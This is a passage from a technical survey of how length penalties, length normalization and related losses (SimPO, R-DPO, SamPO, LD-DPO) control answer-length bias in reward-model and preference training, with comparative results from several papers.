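The same coefficient also has more influence on the AlpacaEval data than on RewardBench, where paired answers are closer in length. In RewardBench, 60% of the pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in the AlpacaEval data. These failures come more from copying the coefficient than from the penalty itself. Scaling α to each model's rewards might have prevented many of them, but Huang and colleagues did not test that.

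The copied coefficient did better when used for training. Five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts were scored, and the model was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Before DPO | DPO, original reward | DPO, penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with the GRM reward model: length-controlled win rate | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
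| The same: average length (characters) | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 |
| Gemma-2-9B with the FsfairX reward model: length-controlled win rate | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 |
| The same: average length (characters) | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 |

In both cases the penalty cancelled nearly all the growth in length and raised the length-controlled win rate. The paper's own correction scored only about two points higher, so the simple, untuned penalty provided at least two-thirds of the improvement. Its success was partly luck, since the same penalty value worked unevenly across other reward models.

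### When the penalty fails to train

Singhal and colleagues had a much worse experience with the penalty. They tested it in 2023 alongside three other changes to PPO and three changes to the reward model's training data:

- They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values stopped the policy from learning.
- They dropped long outputs. Whenever an answer exceeded a threshold, 24 tokens above N, they replaced it with another answer from the same batch, so that the policy never learned from it.
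- They scaled the reward by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation.
- They balanced the preference data, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference.
- They added 25% more training pairs, in which a real answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt.
- They trained the reward model on only about half the data, keeping pairs on which an earlier model had low confidence.

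The table gives the average length in tokens and the share of comparisons in which simulated annotators preferred the answer to one from ordinary PPO.

| Singhal and colleagues, 2023 | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
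| Long outputs dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced data | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of these changes worked on all three data sets. On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 with no significant loss in win rate (49%), but on RLCD it lowered the win rate to 41%. The penalty gave the shortest answers on RLCD but lowered the win rate by 6 points, and it failed on the other two data sets.

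"Failed" here means that the reward did not rise during training. On WebGPT, this may be due more to the reward model than to the penalty. Only about 2% of the reward gained there in ordinary PPO was independent of length, so a policy that could not gain reward from longer answers had little else to learn. That explanation does not fit Stack, where the share was 53%. The strength of the penalty may also have been wrong. Singhal and colleagues report similar patterns with other values of N and similar failures with several variants, including a penalty that applies only above a threshold, but they give no results for a range of strengths. *ODIN* later got better policies with a tuned penalty, on different data and with a different base model, so the failures are not inherent to the method.

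Reward scaling is closely related to the KL penalty. Subtracting the average reward does not change the optimal policy, and dividing by σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ. On WebGPT, the two interventions led to almost the same average reward (−0.05 and −0.06) and similar lengths. Annotators preferred the answers from reward scaling more often, 49% against 45%, but with 500 prompts this gap could be noise.

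Balancing the data produced the best single result. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model shortened the model's answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the annotators preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Such annotators tend to favor long answers, so a win with answers little more than half as long is fairly convincing. Yet the balanced reward model ranked only 61.9% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for the ordinary one, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have discarded it.

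Balancing reduced accuracy to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and hardly weakened the length bias on RLCD. The mismatched pairs worked better on the reward models, lowering their correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD without reducing accuracy. On RLCD, however, the resulting policy wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO did.

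### One rate for every length and every prompt

Tuning α well still leaves two problems, because the penalty is a straight line and the same line applies to every prompt.

A reward model's length bias may not be linear. For example, it might add 0.01 points per token up to 200 tokens and nothing after that. An α of 0.01 then exactly cancels the bias between answers of 100 and 200 tokens, but it takes 2 points from a 400-token answer relative to a 200-token one, even though both received the same bonus for length. Halving α leaves the 200-token answer half a point too high relative to the 100-token one and still takes an undeserved point from the 400-token answer. In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues suggest that their reward model did better partly because a linear penalty can remove only linear correlation.

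Prompts also differ in how much they gain from length. Suppose quality peaks at length L\* and drops by k(|y| − L\*)²/2 at other lengths, where a small k means quality changes slowly with length. If α exceeds the bias by 0.002, the best penalized answer is 0.002/k tokens too short. For a factual question with k = 0.0001, that is 20 tokens and a quality loss of 0.02. For an open-ended request with k = 0.00001, it is 200 tokens and a loss of 0.2. An α that causes little loss on average can therefore cause most of that loss on requests that need long answers.

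The penalty is also the same for every kind of token. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a policy trained with the penalty was asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. It corrected the sum, then used most of its 69 tokens to restate the correction and offer further help. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that a penalty can leave padding in place.

Finally, the right α is negative for reward models that already favor short answers, like some of those that Fein and colleagues tested.

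### The penalty in group-relative training

Recent studies often use GRPO or a relative of it, and this changes what α does. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the advantage under an additive length term. For the plain penalty it comes to

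[ (r − r̄) − α(|y| − L̄) ] / √( σ_r² + α²σ_L² − 2α·Cov(r, |y|) ),

where r̄ and L̄ are the group's average reward and length, and σ_r and σ_L their standard deviations.

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, r − r̄, σ_r and the covariance are all zero. The α in the numerator and denominator then cancels, leaving −(|y| − L̄)/σ_L. However small α is, the policy is pushed just as strongly towards the shorter answers in that group. In groups with widely spread rewards, the same α may have little effect. The effect of a fixed α therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and it changes as the policy's answers become more alike.

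Some implementations, including the one in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, don't divide by the standard deviation. A small α then has only a small effect, but the penalty can still turn a negative advantage into a positive one, or the reverse. In the example with A, B and C, the average quality is 1.43, so A, at 1.2, is below average and training on quality alone would make it less likely. Once α exceeds about 0.0118, A's advantage becomes positive and training reinforces it. C does not fall behind A until α reaches 0.0152, so an α that still ranks all three answers correctly can reinforce a below-average one.

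*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also varied the strength of an additive penalty. At every strength, the policy quickly shortened its answers and the task reward fell, whereas a penalty that multiplies the reward avoided the fall. The paper does not say whether these runs used chat or reasoning prompts. If the reward came from a reward model that favors length, a working penalty should lower it somewhat, because the policy no longer earns reward for extra words. The fall would show lost quality only if the reward measured quality without bias.

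Its chat benchmarks include no run with an additive penalty. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* reports fronts on open-ended prompts over a range of strengths for three redesigned length controls, but not for the plain penalty α|y|. Among these studies, *ODIN* (2024) still has the most thorough test of the plain penalty on chat data, a search over α with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model.

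## Length-normalized likelihood

The second simple control changes the reward inside a preference loss. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

r(x,y) = β · Σ log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. A longer answer adds more terms. Suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.01 and β is 0.1. A chosen answer of 300 tokens then has a reward of 0.3, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a reward of 0.1. The chosen answer leads by 0.2 through length alone. Dividing each reward by the number of tokens gives both answers 0.001, and the gap is zero.

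Summing log-ratios can also favor short answers, because the sum is the average log-ratio times the length, and the average can be negative. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely than they were under the reference policy, since the loss only requires the rejected one to fall further. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and found an average log-ratio of −0.30 across 58,655 tokens. At their β of 0.03, a 300-token answer with that average scores about 1.8 lower than a 100-token one.

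### SimPO and length-normalized DPO

The best-known loss of this kind comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, short for simple preference optimization. It drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability as the reward:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ).

The margin γ is a positive constant. When the chosen answer leads by γ, the loss equals DPO's loss for a tie, so the policy has to separate the two answers by more than under DPO to reach the same loss.

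Length-normalized likelihood was motivated partly by length and partly by a mismatch between the DPO reward and generation. A trained policy generates text from its own probabilities, without using the reference policy, so an answer with a high DPO reward may still be unlikely. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

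Without a reference policy, some correction for length is hard to avoid. Token log-probabilities are negative, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. If tokens average −1, a 300-token answer totals −300 and a 100-token answer −100. With β at 0.1, the longer answer's score starts 20 lower. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the policy has to close that gap by making long text much more probable. DPO avoids most of this because it subtracts the reference policy's totals, which are almost the same as the policy's at the start of training.

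Length-normalized DPO is a smaller change. It keeps the reference policy and divides the log-ratios:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Length-normalized DPO and SimPO differ only in what they subtract from β times the policy's gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. Length-normalized DPO subtracts β times the reference policy's gap, which varies from pair to pair, while SimPO subtracts a constant γ. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) therefore describe γ in *RainbowPO* as a stand-in for a reference policy, and their method mixes the two kinds of reference.

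RRHF, a ranking loss from 2023, and ORPO, another loss without a reference policy, both used average log-probabilities before SimPO made them popular.

Either version needs a much larger β than a loss based on sums. Im and colleagues found that the best β for a normalized version of DPO was 33 to 300 times the best β for ordinary DPO, depending on the model.

### Why normalization is not a penalty

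Zhao, Winata and colleagues describe the normalized reward as equivalent to a penalized one with a particular α, which may depend on the prompt. This is true for choosing the single best answer. Let R be an answer's total reward, |y| its length, and α\* the highest R/|y| among the candidates. Then R − α\*|y| is zero for the answer with that highest average and at most zero for the others, so the same answer is best under both rewards.

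Length normalization and a per-token penalty rank the remaining answers differently. Suppose the best average reward per token is 0.02. A 300-token answer with a total reward of 3 and a 50-token answer with a total of 0.5 both average 0.01, so normalization ranks them equally. A penalty of 0.02 per token gives them −3 and −0.5, so the shorter answer ranks higher. A preference loss compares pairs of answers, so it depends on these differences as well as on which answer ranks first.

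Looking at one extra token makes the difference clearer. If it adds ρ to the total, the average changes by

(ρ − R/|y|) / (|y| + 1).

An extra token raises the normalized score if its reward is above the answer's average so far. Under a length penalty, it raises the score if its reward is above α, which is the same for every answer. Normalization therefore acts like a length penalty with α set to the answer's own average, and when that average is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus. SimPO's averages are always negative, so dividing by length helps long answers compared with summing. In the example above, it removes the longer answer's 20-point disadvantage.

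### What the labels can still teach

Normalization stops length from scaling the implicit reward, but the policy can still learn from labels that favor long answers. A toy policy shows how. Suppose training can change only s, the chance that the policy stops after each token. An answer of n tokens contains n − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop, so its average log-probability is

log(1 − s) + (1/n) · log( s/(1 − s) ).

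The chosen answer's lead over the rejected one is then

(1/|y_l| − 1/|y_w|) · log( (1 − s)/s ).

If the chosen answer is longer, this lead grows as s falls, so minimizing the loss trains the policy to stop later. The opposite happens if the chosen answer is shorter.

When the chosen answer is longer, the summed lead, (|y_w| − |y_l|) · log(1 − s), also grows as s falls. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the policy's average length doubles from 200 tokens to 400, the summed lead rises by 0.50 and the normalized lead by 0.0046. With typical values of β (0.1 for the sum and 2 for the average), the reward gap rises by 0.050 and 0.009 respectively. In this example, normalization makes the incentive to write longer answers about five times weaker but doesn't remove it. A large enough length penalty would reverse it.

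### SimPO without normalization

Meng and colleagues retrained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models using SimPO without length normalization. They had fine-tuned Mistral-Base themselves on open data, while Mistral-Instruct's makers had already tuned it to follow instructions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, later ran SimPO without normalization on four setups, including one with the same Mistral-Instruct model and training data. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

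| | Length-controlled, with normalization | Length-controlled, without | Raw, with normalization | Raw, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 11.9 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 19.1 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct | 30.2 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.8 | 42.4 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
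| The same, with labels from a stronger reward model | 55.6 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 72.4 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

In the first two rows, normalization appears necessary. Meng and colleagues found that policies trained without it wrote long, repetitive text. These policies also had a negative reward gap on training pairs with a shorter chosen answer, meaning they gave the rejected answer a higher reward. With normalization, the average gap was positive at every length difference.

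They say answers were up to 25% shorter with normalization in most cases, but their averages show a maximum of 21%. On AlpacaEval 2, normalization shortened Mistral-Base's answers from 2,345 to 1,868 characters, or 20%. On Arena-Hard, it shortened Mistral-Base's answers by 18% and Mistral-Instruct's by 21%. The 25% figure fits the reverse comparison, since the unnormalized answers were about 25% longer than the normalized ones. Mistral-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 6% longer with normalization.

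Wu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Removing normalization lowered the length-controlled win rate by between 1 and 6 points on three setups and did not lower it on Mistral-Instruct, where Meng and colleagues had seen a 13-point drop. The raw win rate rose on all four. This pattern would be expected if the unnormalized policies wrote longer answers of similar quality, but Wu and colleagues do not report lengths for these runs.

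Both teams trained Mistral-Instruct on the same data, so tuning most likely explains their disagreement. Meng and colleagues searched β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, a range that suits average log-likelihoods. With summed log-likelihoods, those values would make the loss extremely sensitive to small changes in probability, and the paper lists no separate search for the version without normalization. The comparison may therefore have made length normalization look better than it is. Even with better tuning, this ablation would only show the effect of normalization in a loss without a reference policy, where there is the most length bias to correct.

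### SimPO against DPO

SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all of Meng and colleagues' setups. In the four main setups, it also beat Park and colleagues' version of DPO, which adds a length term to the loss, by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SimPO's effect on response length was mixed.

| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Length before (characters) | Length after DPO | Length after SimPO | SimPO compared with DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO |
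|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | +26% | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | +13% | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | +21% | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | −3% | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| The same, with labels from a stronger reward model | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,777 | −11% | 48.2 | 53.7 |

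The clearest case is Mistral-Base, whose answers doubled in length under a loss that divides by length. Meng and colleagues say its preference data had a strong length bias, so the result is consistent with the toy policy, which learns to stop later when the chosen answers are longer. SimPO made the answers shorter than its unnormalized version did, but longer than DPO did.

Part of the growth may come from the margin, γ. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang et al., 2025) found that as γ increased, answers got longer and the win rate rose, then fell. But γ can't explain the whole pattern. Mistral-Instruct had the smallest margin in the main table, 0.3, yet its answers were 21% longer than DPO's, while Llama-3-Instruct had a margin of 1.4 and its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

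Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the length-controlled rate is lower (32.1 against 34.8). The argument would be weak even without this exception, because the length correction raises a score whenever the judge favors longer answers and the policy's answers are shorter than the benchmark's baseline answers. A policy can double the length of its answers and still benefit from the correction if they were short enough to begin with. Meng and colleagues also say that SimPO's answers on Arena-Hard are only around 5% longer than DPO's, but their reported averages range from 5% shorter to 25% longer.

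SimPO produced shorter answers in later runs on newer models. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), its answers were about 8% shorter than DPO's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. Its length-controlled win rate on the Llama model was 44.0, against 41.8 for DPO. (DPO's two Gemma win rates seem to be swapped in this paper, since *AlphaDPO* lists the same figures the other way round.) Zhao, Winata and colleagues found that answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were 13% shorter after one pass through the data and 19% shorter after three.

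SimPO's lead is less reliable than its first results suggested. Im and colleagues confirmed the lead on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But on OLMo-7B-SFT, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 5.2, compared with 9.0 for DPO, which they attribute to difficulties in applying SimPO to that model.

Meng and colleagues tuned every method in the original study, but their search ranges allowed 48 combinations of β, γ and learning rate for SimPO and only 12 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO. Choosing the best result from more runs favors SimPO somewhat, though luck alone seems unlikely to explain a lead of 4 to 6 points in every setup.

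### Adding normalization to DPO

SimPO normalizes by length, drops DPO's reference policy and adds a margin, so the cleanest test of normalization is to add it to DPO and change nothing else except β. Meng and colleagues did this for their two Mistral models. On Mistral-Base, normalization raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's 21.5%, so dropping the reference policy and adding the margin helped little once DPO had normalization. On Mistral-Instruct, normalization lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO raised it to 32.1%.

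They attribute the contrast to the data. The chosen answers for Mistral-Base tended to be longer than the rejected ones, whereas for Mistral-Instruct the two had similar lengths. This could explain why normalization didn't help Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowered the score by 5 points. If all answers had exactly the same length, dividing by it would only rescale β, and a suitable β would restore ordinary DPO. A poorly matched β is therefore a plausible cause, but the paper's tables of settings do not cover these runs or give the lengths of the answers.

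Zhao, Winata and colleagues provide both. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, then added components one at a time. When they added normalization, they searched for a new β and kept the learning rate and other settings the same.

| Zhao, Winata and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | DPO, tuned further | Length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 41.9 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
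| Raw win rate, same judge | 42.3 | 43.9 | 42.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate, Llama-3-70B as judge | 57.8 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Average length (characters) | 2,169 | 2,284 | 1,942 |

Compared with the first version of DPO, normalization made answers 10% shorter at the same raw win rate and raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points. The middle column comes from a different part of the paper, where DPO was tuned further for comparison with the finished method. Against this stronger DPO, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points, which is within the noise, while the difference in length grows to 15%. In this experiment, normalization mostly made answers shorter, and better tuning of DPO could match most of the gain in score.

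The margin γ did not help when the objective kept the reference policy. Adding it changed the length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 41.7 for ordinary DPO and from 44.3 to 42.8 for length-normalized DPO. Meng and colleagues likewise found that adding a margin to DPO did not help on Mistral-Base and made results worse on Mistral-Instruct. This fits the view that γ replaces the reference policy and so adds little when the reference policy is still present.

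The gain from normalization depends on the rest of the method. The full RainbowPO method also mixes reference policies, warms up the learning rate differently and weights some pairs more heavily. Removing only normalization from it lowered the length-controlled win rate from 51.7 to 45.7 and lengthened answers from 1,878 to 2,108 characters. Normalization therefore added 6.0 points in the full method, compared with 2.4 in plain DPO.

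The 2026 experiments by Im and colleagues provide less evidence about length normalization than their paper's title might suggest, because "normalized" there refers mainly to a term in the loss that keeps the combined probability of the two answers near its starting value. Their method, N-DPO, uses both that term and division by length. On the three models, N-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than ordinary DPO's. In a separate test, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than that of length-normalized DPO without the extra term.

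Some of N-DPO's advantage therefore comes from the new term. Estimating how much comes from length normalization would require comparing the two tests, but N-DPO's scores differ between them. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scores 25.5 in one and 22.1 in the other, a larger difference than the effect being estimated. Im and colleagues also don't report answer lengths.

### Open recipes and a different kind of division

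Length normalization has spread beyond papers on preference losses. According to Gupta and colleagues, SimPO inspired its use in Tülu, an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining. Developers may choose length normalization for overall benchmark scores or stable training as much as for shorter answers, so its use in Tülu is weak evidence that it shortens them.

Some versions of GRPO also divide by the number of tokens, but they only spread an answer's advantage over its tokens, leaving the reward and the advantage itself unchanged. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer. This discourages long bad answers less per token than short bad ones, which can encourage length.

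## Preference losses with an added length term

Park and colleagues added a length penalty directly to the DPO loss, so it doesn't require a separate reward model. Later papers use the result, R-DPO (regularized DPO), as a standard baseline. Two newer methods, SamPO and LD-DPO, instead change how much an answer's tokens count.

### From the penalized objective to R-DPO

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a length penalty, given earlier. Solving that formula for r, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

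r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

Here r is still the reward that explains the annotators' choices, including any preference for length. As in DPO, log Z(x) drops out, and the loss becomes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The added term penalizes length, even though its plus sign seems to favor a longer chosen answer. The sum inside the sigmoid has to fit the label, so the policy only has to learn the part of the chosen answer's lead that the length term doesn't supply. Suppose the labels imply a lead of 1.5 for a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer. With α at 0.01, the length term supplies 1.0 and the policy learns the other 0.5. If the chosen answer were 100 tokens shorter, the length term would be −1.0 and the policy would have to learn a lead of 2.5. The policy's implicit reward therefore approaches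 r − α|y|, the same reward that reinforcement learning with a length penalty maximizes, so R-DPO is that length penalty written as a preference loss.

The length term changes how much each pair counts during training. DPO multiplies a pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the expression inside the loss's sigmoid, including the length term. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so m is just the length term.

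| α | Weight when the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer | Weight when it is 100 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

At 0.05, the loss almost ignores the first kind of pair. At 0.5, a difference of only 10 tokens has the same effect.

Unlike the coefficient of a penalty on a separate reward model, α here has a fixed unit. Reward gaps in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds, so an α of 0.01 means that 100 extra tokens account for one unit of log-odds in the labels. The data therefore suggest a starting value for α, the log-odds per extra token. For a weak bias, this is roughly twice the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers, divided by the variance of the length difference. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, the figures from Park and colleagues give about 0.0007 for the Anthropic dialogues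 and 0.014 for the Reddit summaries. Correlated lengths would raise both estimates. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 on the dialogues, several times what seems necessary to fit the labels.

### What R-DPO gained over DPO

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on both data sets with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. For the summaries, they report α as 0.2 and 0.5 in the main text but 0.02 and 0.05 in the appendix. The appendix values fit the rest of the paper better.

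At the same β, R-DPO shortened answers considerably. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of up to 20% comes from comparing R-DPO at a low β with ordinary DPO at a β of 0.5, where their answers were about the same length. R-DPO's win rate was nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. So a length penalty is a better way to shorten answers than a strong KL penalty. The comparison does not include length normalization.

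R-DPO also kept improving for longer than ordinary DPO in one dialogue experiment. DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. R-DPO improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

In a small test with the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, R-DPO showed almost no benefit over DPO. It scored 6.50 on MT-Bench against DPO's 6.48, with answers of 269 tokens against 276. R-DPO scored higher than DPO on the first turn of each conversation, where its answers were slightly longer, and lower on the second, with 5.71 against 5.81.

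The length term may not control length exploitation outside the training data. On the dataset's answers, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a negative one when α was large. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as exploitation outside the training distribution, but part of the effect would probably appear even without a preference for length. A policy's own tokens are on average more likely under the policy than under the reference model, so the sum of their log-ratios tends to grow with the length of the answer.

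### R-DPO and SimPO in SimPO's own tables

Meng and colleagues compared R-DPO with SimPO, the reference-free loss that averages log-probabilities. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 results.

| Setup | R-DPO's length compared with DPO's | SimPO's length compared with R-DPO's | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, R-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
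| Mistral-Base | −10% | +40% | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | −1% | +23% | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | −4% | +17% | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −2% | −2% | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| The same, with labels from a stronger reward model | −3% | −8% | 48.2 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

R-DPO barely differed from DPO except on Mistral-Base, where the preference data had a strong length bias. SimPO had a higher win rate than R-DPO in every setup, but its answers were much longer in three of them. The most useful comparison is on Llama-3-Instruct, where their answers were nearly the same length. SimPO's raw win rate there was 40.5%, against 37.8% for R-DPO, so its lead does not depend on any length correction.

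On Arena-Hard, which had no length control, SimPO led by about 5 to 9 points in the setups where its answers were longer. In the two Llama-3-Instruct setups, where its answers were shorter, it led by 0.7 and 1.4 points, within the margin of error.

R-DPO's search covered as many combinations of settings as SimPO's, but its range was less suitable because it left out mild penalties. The search tried α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Even at 0.05, pairs in which the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer have almost no effect on training, and Park and colleagues had mostly used values at or below that. SimPO also received some extra tuning for the last row, where its settings (β of 10 and γ of 3) lie outside its listed range.

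### SamPO

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers instead of adding a length term. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, SamPO draws 100 tokens at random from the chosen answer, adds up their log-ratios, and compares the total with that of the whole rejected answer.

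Averaged over the random draws, the difference in implicit reward is

β · min(|y_w|, |y_l|) · (average log-ratio of y_w − average log-ratio of y_l).

SamPO is a noisy form of length-normalized DPO, with β multiplied by the length of the shorter answer, so pairs with a short answer get less weight. Lu and colleagues also tested a version without sampling, which multiplies the difference between the per-token averages by the mean length of the two answers.

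They trained Tülu-2-13B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 60,000 preference pairs. Their tables label R-DPO "Length-normed DPO", although R-DPO does not normalize by length.

| Lu and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | Tülu-2-13B: length-controlled win rate | Tülu-2-13B: tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length-controlled win rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
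| Before preference training | 10.0 | 262 | 22.9 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 372 | 23.2 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4 | 250 | 27.4 | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8 | 336 | 31.3 | 375 |
| DPO with averaging | 14.5 | 283 | not tested | not tested |
| SamPO | 17.6 | 339 | 32.0 | 375 |

SamPO had the best score on both models, but R-DPO produced much shorter answers on Tülu. The setup also favored SamPO. R-DPO was run with only one α, 0.01. SimPO was trained for one pass through the data and the other methods for three, because SimPO's performance collapsed in longer runs with a small β. When SamPO was also trained for one pass on the Llama model, at its usual β of 0.1, its length-controlled win rate was 29.1, below SimPO's 31.3. Lowering β to 0.01 raised the win rate to 33.1 and cut the answers from 420 tokens to 317. SamPO's small lead over SimPO therefore depends on longer training or a lower β.

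The results with Pythia-2.8B are harder to interpret. On the Anthropic dialogues, SamPO's answers beat those of the supervised model 82.8% of the time, against 74.5% for DPO, 69.0% for R-DPO and 78.9% for SimPO. SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens, while SimPO's averaged only 15 and included replies such as "Sure!". DPO averaged 250 tokens and R-DPO 246, but generation stopped at 256, so most of those answers probably hit the limit. The table also lists the same length for R-DPO and an unrelated method, so one of the entries may be an error. DPO combined with ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers did better than SamPO, with a win rate of 86.1% and an average of 41 tokens.

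On the Reddit summaries, SamPO won 65.7% of comparisons, DPO 61.0%, R-DPO 58.1% and SimPO 33.3%. SamPO's summaries were also the longest of the four, at 70 tokens against 54 for DPO, so equalizing the token counts evidently does not guarantee shorter answers.

A human evaluation favored SamPO over DPO but did not include R-DPO or SimPO. Thirty annotators judged whether a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play tasks were acceptable. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. Lu and colleagues do not report how long these answers were.

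They also trained Tülu with DPO only on pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. It averaged 40.6 over five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, compared with 52.0 when they used all pairs. Training with SamPO on the same shorter-answer pairs gave an average of 49.7. R-DPO with a large α comes close to training on such pairs alone, so it might lower scores in a similar way.

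### LD-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep every token but give less weight to the end of the longer answer. Let ℓ be the length of the shorter answer in the pair. Their method, LD-DPO, replaces the longer answer's log-probability with

(sum over the first ℓ tokens) + w · (sum over the remaining tokens),

where w is between 0 and 1. (They call this weight α.) With w at 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. With w at 0, only the first ℓ tokens count.

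Their argument for it starts from the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability. This derivative is larger for less probable answers, which tend to be longer. But training changes the model's parameters, and a small change in them moves an answer's probability in proportion to that probability, so this effect cancels. The remaining problem is simpler, which is that a longer answer contributes more terms to the sum of token log-probabilities.

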